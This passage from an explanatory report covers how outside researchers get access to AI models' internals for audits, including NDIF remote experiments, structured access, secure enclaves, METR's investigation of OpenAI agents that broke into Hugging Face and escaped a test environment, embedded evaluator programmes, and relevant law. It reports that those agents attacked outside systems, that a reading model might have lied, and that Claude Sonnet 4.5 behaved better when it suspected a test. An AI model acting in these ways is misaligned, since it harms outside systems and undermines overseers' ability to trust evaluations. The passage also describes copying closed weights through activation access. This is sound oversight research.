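In a test closer to a real audit, they then trained a network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families take dying patients home. Astra identified this group almost exactly in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. On a network with no such bias, it raised a false alarm in one of six runs, one in which it had the weights.

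The ability to calculate mattered far more. Without it, Astra had to work from weights printed in its prompt, and on networks with 3,457 weights it recovered one kind of relationship in all three runs but another in only one of three. In a related study by Nusrat and Nusrat, a model with few queries and no calculator did worse than one reading the weights. Liu and Yang conclude that the budget for queries and calculation determines the result.

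Only one of the tasks, repairing the biased network, required the weights, and it had the worst result. The aim was to raise the predicted log-odds of death by 1.6 for the affected women and leave everyone else's unchanged. With the calculator, Astra raised the women's log-odds by 1.48 to 1.49 but also shifted other patients' log-odds by about 0.2 on average. A short script did slightly better than Astra.

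These networks are easy to explore from outside because they have at most 20 inputs and respond smoothly to changes in them. For example, one planted relationship raised the risk of death only when two laboratory values were both high. Checking a pair of inputs for this takes four queries, with all the other inputs held fixed:

interaction = f(high, high) − f(high, low) − f(low, high) + f(low, low)

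The planted effect adds about 1.6 to the log-odds in the first query and almost nothing in the others, so the result is about 1.6. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, so at four queries per pair, 760 queries are enough to check them all.

A language model can't be searched like this, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰² prompts of 20 tokens. Its replies can also change abruptly. If a poisoned model responds to one trigger word, prompts with similar words may give no hint of it. Liu and Yang's networks also weren't trained to hide anything. Their result probably applies to many small models that work on tables of patient data, but it is weak evidence about chatbots. It concerns only what a network computes, not how.

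### Matching access to the question

These studies seem to disagree in large part because they address different questions. The table lists the access needed to answer each one.

| Question | Access |
|---|---|
| Can the system do this at all? | Queries, since one example is enough |
| How often does it do this, or how unequal are its results? | Queries and a realistic sample of inputs |
| Did the developer return the model's real answer? | Weights to rerun the query, or activations to check it |
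| Is this reply a familiar kind of lie? | One layer of activations, or a few thousand labelled transcripts |
| Is the model weaker than it could be? | Permission to train it |
| Which parts of the network produce this behaviour? | Weights, activations and enough compute to run altered versions |
| Why did the model learn this? | Training data and checkpoints, preferably from several training runs |

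An auditor who can't get a closed model's weights may be able to study an open-weight model as a surrogate, though surrogates are least reliable for explaining the closed model's mistakes.

The table omits Casper and colleagues' original concern, how to show that a model will never do something, because no one has yet settled it for a language model, at any level of access. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two related hopes for lie detectors. The weaker hope is that a detector can be one useful tool among several, and their results leave this open. The stronger hope is that a detector could support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is at least a 95% chance it doesn't believe it has a particular goal. They consider the stronger hope well out of reach for current methods, including those with full access to the activations.

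## Can outsiders study a model's internals without being given the weights?

An outsider can study a model's internals without the weights if whoever holds the weights will run the experiment. For open-weight models, a shared research service runs experiments for researchers, which mainly saves them the cost of hardware. For closed models, the owner has to agree and usually decides what the outsider can see and publish.

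### Running an experiment on a shared copy

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project of the US National Science Foundation, keeps large open-weight models loaded on its own GPUs and runs other people's experiments on them. Researchers write the experiments with NNsight, a free extension to PyTorch. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, illustrate the two with a small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. They give the model the prompt "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one feed-forward step to 10, which makes the model produce a word like "lie" instead of "truth". A remote experiment of this kind has six steps:

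1. The researcher names the model and the prompt, then writes in ordinary PyTorch notation which values to change and which to save. Here the code changes three numbers at the last token in layer 16 and saves the model's output.
2. NNsight doesn't run this code straight away. It converts it into an intervention graph, a list of operations that records where each one reads from the model and where it writes back.
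3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF in a standard text format.
4. NDIF passes the graph to the GPUs that hold the model. If the model is too big for one GPU, each holds a slice of the weights and receives the whole graph.
5. The GPUs run the prompt through the model and carry out the researcher's operations at the chosen points.
6. NDIF collects the values marked for saving, and the researcher's computer downloads them. Everything else stays on the server.

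The graph can't contain a loop. For example, an experiment can't use layer 20's output to change layer 10 in the same forward pass, because layer 20's output depends on layer 10's. There are few other restrictions, so researchers can compute gradients, edit weights and train small additions to the model.

The graph is much smaller than the model. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest language model on NDIF's list, takes up 810 GB at 16 bits per weight, so the weights alone would need eleven H100s. It has 126 layers and a residual stream 16,384 numbers wide, so downloading the stream from every layer for a 1,000-token prompt would mean transferring about 4.1 GB. But a researcher doing activation patching can have the server copy the clean activation into the corrupted run, calculate the effect and return a single number.

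Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a university computing cluster and with Petals, which splits a model among many people's computers. On the cluster, researchers have to load the model before each session, and loading time grows almost in proportion to the model's size. NDIF's models are already loaded, and several researchers can use the same copy at once. Petals ran ordinary prompts about as fast as NDIF but was much slower for interventions, because it has to send activations to the researcher's machine to be changed. For one layer of Llama 3.1 405B and a 1,000-token prompt, that would mean sending about 33 MB in each direction.

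In April 2026, NDIF listed four models: Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J-6B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. It can also load other open models on request, including training checkpoints.

### How rarely researchers study large models

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the service partly in response to their survey of 184 interpretability papers. For each paper, they recorded the largest open-weight model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. Among papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%.

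Much better open-weight models were available by then, so a shortage of models can't be the whole explanation. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think the engineering and hardware required deter researchers. That seems likely, though some researchers may pick a small model because it is enough for their question or because earlier papers used it. The survey predates projects such as Goodfire's work on the trillion-weight Kimi K2 Thinking.

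A shared server such as NDIF gives outside researchers the compute to study any open-weight model it can hold. Someone still has to buy the GPUs, and larger models need more of them. Kimi K3 is about seven times the size of Llama 3.1 405B. For a closed model, NDIF has no weights to load, so the experiment has to run on the owner's servers or on machines the owner trusts.

### A research API for a closed model

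An intervention graph doesn't require the weights to be public, so a company could run a similar server for a closed model and let approved researchers send it experiments. Policy researchers call this kind of arrangement structured access. In *Structured Access for Third Party Research* (2023), Bucknall and Trager used interviews and a literature review to identify which forms of access are essential to at least some projects in areas such as interpretability and robustness. One was the ability to change a model's parameters, which an API that returns only text or selected activations wouldn't provide.

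A company that wants to keep its model's weights secret couldn't safely copy NDIF's design as it stands. NNsight lets users read the model's parameters, so a user could save an entire weight matrix with one line of code. The company would have to block this, though it does no harm with Llama, whose weights anyone can download.

Even if direct reads of the weights were blocked, a researcher who can set and read activations could still copy weights. Many steps in a transformer are plain matrix multiplications, y = Wx. If W has two columns, setting x to (1, 0) makes y equal to the first column, and setting x to (0, 1) makes y equal to the second. A matrix with 8,192 inputs has 8,192 columns, and a prompt of 8,192 tokens can test one column at each token, so a single forward pass could copy the whole matrix, apart from rounding errors.

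One defence is to limit how much data leaves the server. The weights of Llama 3.1 70B take up 140 GB, so a researcher who could download only 1 MB a day would need more than 380 years to copy them all. A limit like this would still allow a lot of useful research, since a probe's scores on a thousand prompts take up only about 4 KB. It wouldn't protect small secrets, such as the width of the model or a hidden instruction, and someone might be able to build a rough imitation from much less than 140 GB.

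Under this arrangement, the outsider can use the weights without seeing them, receives selected activations, and uses the company's compute. None of the commercial APIs described earlier offers this access to ordinary customers.

### Secure computing environments

Evaluators may have secrets too, such as their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) considers cryptographic and hardware solutions that would protect both sides at once.

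The hardware approach uses a chip with a protected area whose memory even the machine's operator can't read. The chip signs a fingerprint of the program it is about to run. The company and the evaluator both check that it matches the program they agreed on, and then the company sends the weights and the evaluator sends the tests, both encrypted. The program decrypts them inside the protected area and releases only the agreed results. Cryptographic methods can avoid relying on the chip's design by calculating with encrypted numbers, but this usually takes far more compute.

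In principle, the agreed program could do anything a researcher with the weights could do, including training probes and patching activations. The outsider would receive only the program's results, not the weights or activations. The company or a third party that both sides trust could provide the compute.

This arrangement suits a fixed test much better than open-ended research. Interpretability researchers often look at one result before deciding what to measure next, and each new idea might require both sides to approve another program. The fingerprint also doesn't prove that the company sent the same weights it uses for customers. To check that, the evaluator would need something like Karvonen and colleagues' comparison of activation fingerprints.

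A simpler way to keep the weights secure is to bring the evaluators to the company and have them use its machines.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the researchers were allowed to see.

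OpenAI had planned a single visit from 29 to 31 July, but it invited the team back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August. The extra visits mattered because the first set of transcripts was incomplete. OpenAI had assembled about 285 by searching for signs of a break-in. Before the third visit ended, it added an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check the new set, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript each one came from. It concluded that the agents in its data produced well over 95% of the activity on the board.

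The team couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls this model an internal research prototype that was never intended for release. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and restricted research access to it. The team also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, but it could request data and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

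The investigators did get plenty of compute. They received roughly $400,000 in free credits for a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the team had Sol read them and pick out passages to check by hand. Sol was an awkward choice because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. METR found that Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that Sol had lied.

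The outsiders had transcripts and compute but not the main model's weights or activations. They could read an agent's stated reason for joining the attack, but they couldn't delete a message from its history and run the model again to see whether it still joined. They also couldn't look in the activations for anything the written reasoning left out.

OpenAI had reason to restrict access to the model, since agents running it had just escaped from a test environment. But replaying a finished transcript to collect the model's activations doesn't require tools or an internet connection. This seems much less risky than letting the agents run again, though altered runs that let the model choose new actions would need stronger precautions.

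Even with access to the weights, the job wouldn't have been quick. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 3 million tokens, they would total 3.9 billion tokens, and saving one layer's activations from a model as wide as Llama 3.1 70B would take about 64 TB. With only six days on site, it would have been more realistic to replay a few hundred key moments.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

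METR took no payment from OpenAI beyond the free credits, but it depends on companies for future invitations. It admits that its team worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected some decisions during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders should work inside companies long before an incident. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, notes that external evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The model that attacked Hugging Face was still internal, so pre-release tests of a final version could not have caught it.

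Apollo also worries that models can recognize tests. Henry describes an experiment on this problem that an outsider who could only send prompts could not have run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took the harmful action in 100 scenarios designed to elicit it, but its responses expressed suspicion of a test in more than 80% of them. Anthropic's researchers then steered its activations away from directions that seemed to represent this suspicion. With some of those directions, the model took the harmful action up to 8 or 9% of the time.

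In September 2026, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems, after Anthropic had promised to bring in independent evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement, and Apollo and Transluce have published their own terms.

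| Organization | What it will study | Models | Activations | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Selected released and unreleased models, and training checkpoints | Not listed | OpenAI provides it |
| Goodfire | Training runs, using model internals | Not named | Yes | Not listed |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints from that run | Not listed | An agreed amount |
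| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful, at least one of them internal | Not listed | OpenAI pays for it |

Access to a checkpoint might include its internals or only permission to send it prompts. OpenAI's announcement refers to METR sampling the checkpoints, which suggests that METR could only send prompts.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use the models, read their raw reasoning, and examine transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They work on OpenAI's devices, and OpenAI must approve each of them. They can ask for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. But it can't publish results about internal-only models. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight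 body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

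Critics think this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Employees often know about problems that an outsider wouldn't think to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz agrees that the terms don't meet Altman's promise but welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

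### Goodfire's work on OpenAI's models

Of the four, only Goodfire has a stated role that clearly involves reading activations. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says Goodfire's interpretability researchers will use their own software to analyse "model internals". Their main task is to monitor and debug training runs, so at least some of the models will be unfinished. The announcement doesn't specify whether they can alter activations or only read them, though debugging would be much harder without altering them.

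Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The work could be valuable, because a fault is usually easier to fix during training than after release, but it is quite different from an audit for the public. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* raises a further question about independence. OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026 while their staff were trying to understand the security breaches. Goodfire reportedly turned down a sale, which Mowshowitz takes as a good sign about its motives. But a company that might receive another offer still has a reason to stay on good terms with a potential buyer whose models it examines.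 Goodfire also has ties to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which is one of its investors.

### What the law requires

Outsiders depend on invitations largely because the law rarely gives them a right of access. Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. That seems broad enough to cover activations, but the power belongs to the Commission, not to researchers in general.

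The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the models' written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The code makes an exception for models that are no riskier than ones already assessed. These evaluators get more access than an ordinary API account provides, but the written reasoning doesn't show them the model's activations.

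California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, how much outside evaluators were involved. A company could comply by reporting that it had involved none. The law also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, which could help researchers run open-weight models but wouldn't give them access to closed ones.

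The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to give the Department of Energy information about those systems on request, which could include the code, training data and weights. Like the Commission's power in Europe, this would give access to a government and not directly to independent researchers.

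### Security, secrecy and independent checks

Companies' strongest argument for restricting access is security. Anyone who can reach the weights might steal them, or have their account stolen by someone who will. Having outsiders work on the company's machines removes much of this risk, and so does screening their backgrounds. But screening also lets a company choose who examines it. OpenAI says it can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds, but an outside body could do this just as well.

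Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the evidence for a finding may itself be secret. If an unusual training method caused a fault, explaining the fault could reveal the method. Letting evaluators state that a redaction weakened their case is a sensible compromise, and OpenAI's agreements with Transluce and Apollo both allow it. Readers then know that something is missing, but they still can't judge the evidence themselves. Giving an oversight committee an unredacted copy helps only if the committee is willing and able to act on it.

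Privacy is a good reason to keep evaluators away from customers' conversations, particularly since activations can reveal the text that produced them, but it is a weaker reason to withhold internals altogether. Much of the work Transluce and METR are doing concerns training and evaluation runs, which a company can usually share without exposing its customers. Apollo's plan to look for misbehaviour during internal use is more sensitive because the transcripts may contain employees' work.

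Even a well-run assessment of a closed model is difficult to repeat. With an open-weight model, a researcher can publish the intervention graph, and anyone with an NDIF account can run the same operations on the same weights. Goodfire could publish its analysis code and demonstrate it on an open-weight model, but that would let others check only the method, not the findings about OpenAI's models. A second team could check those findings only by running the analysis on the same checkpoint, which OpenAI would have to keep and give the team access to.
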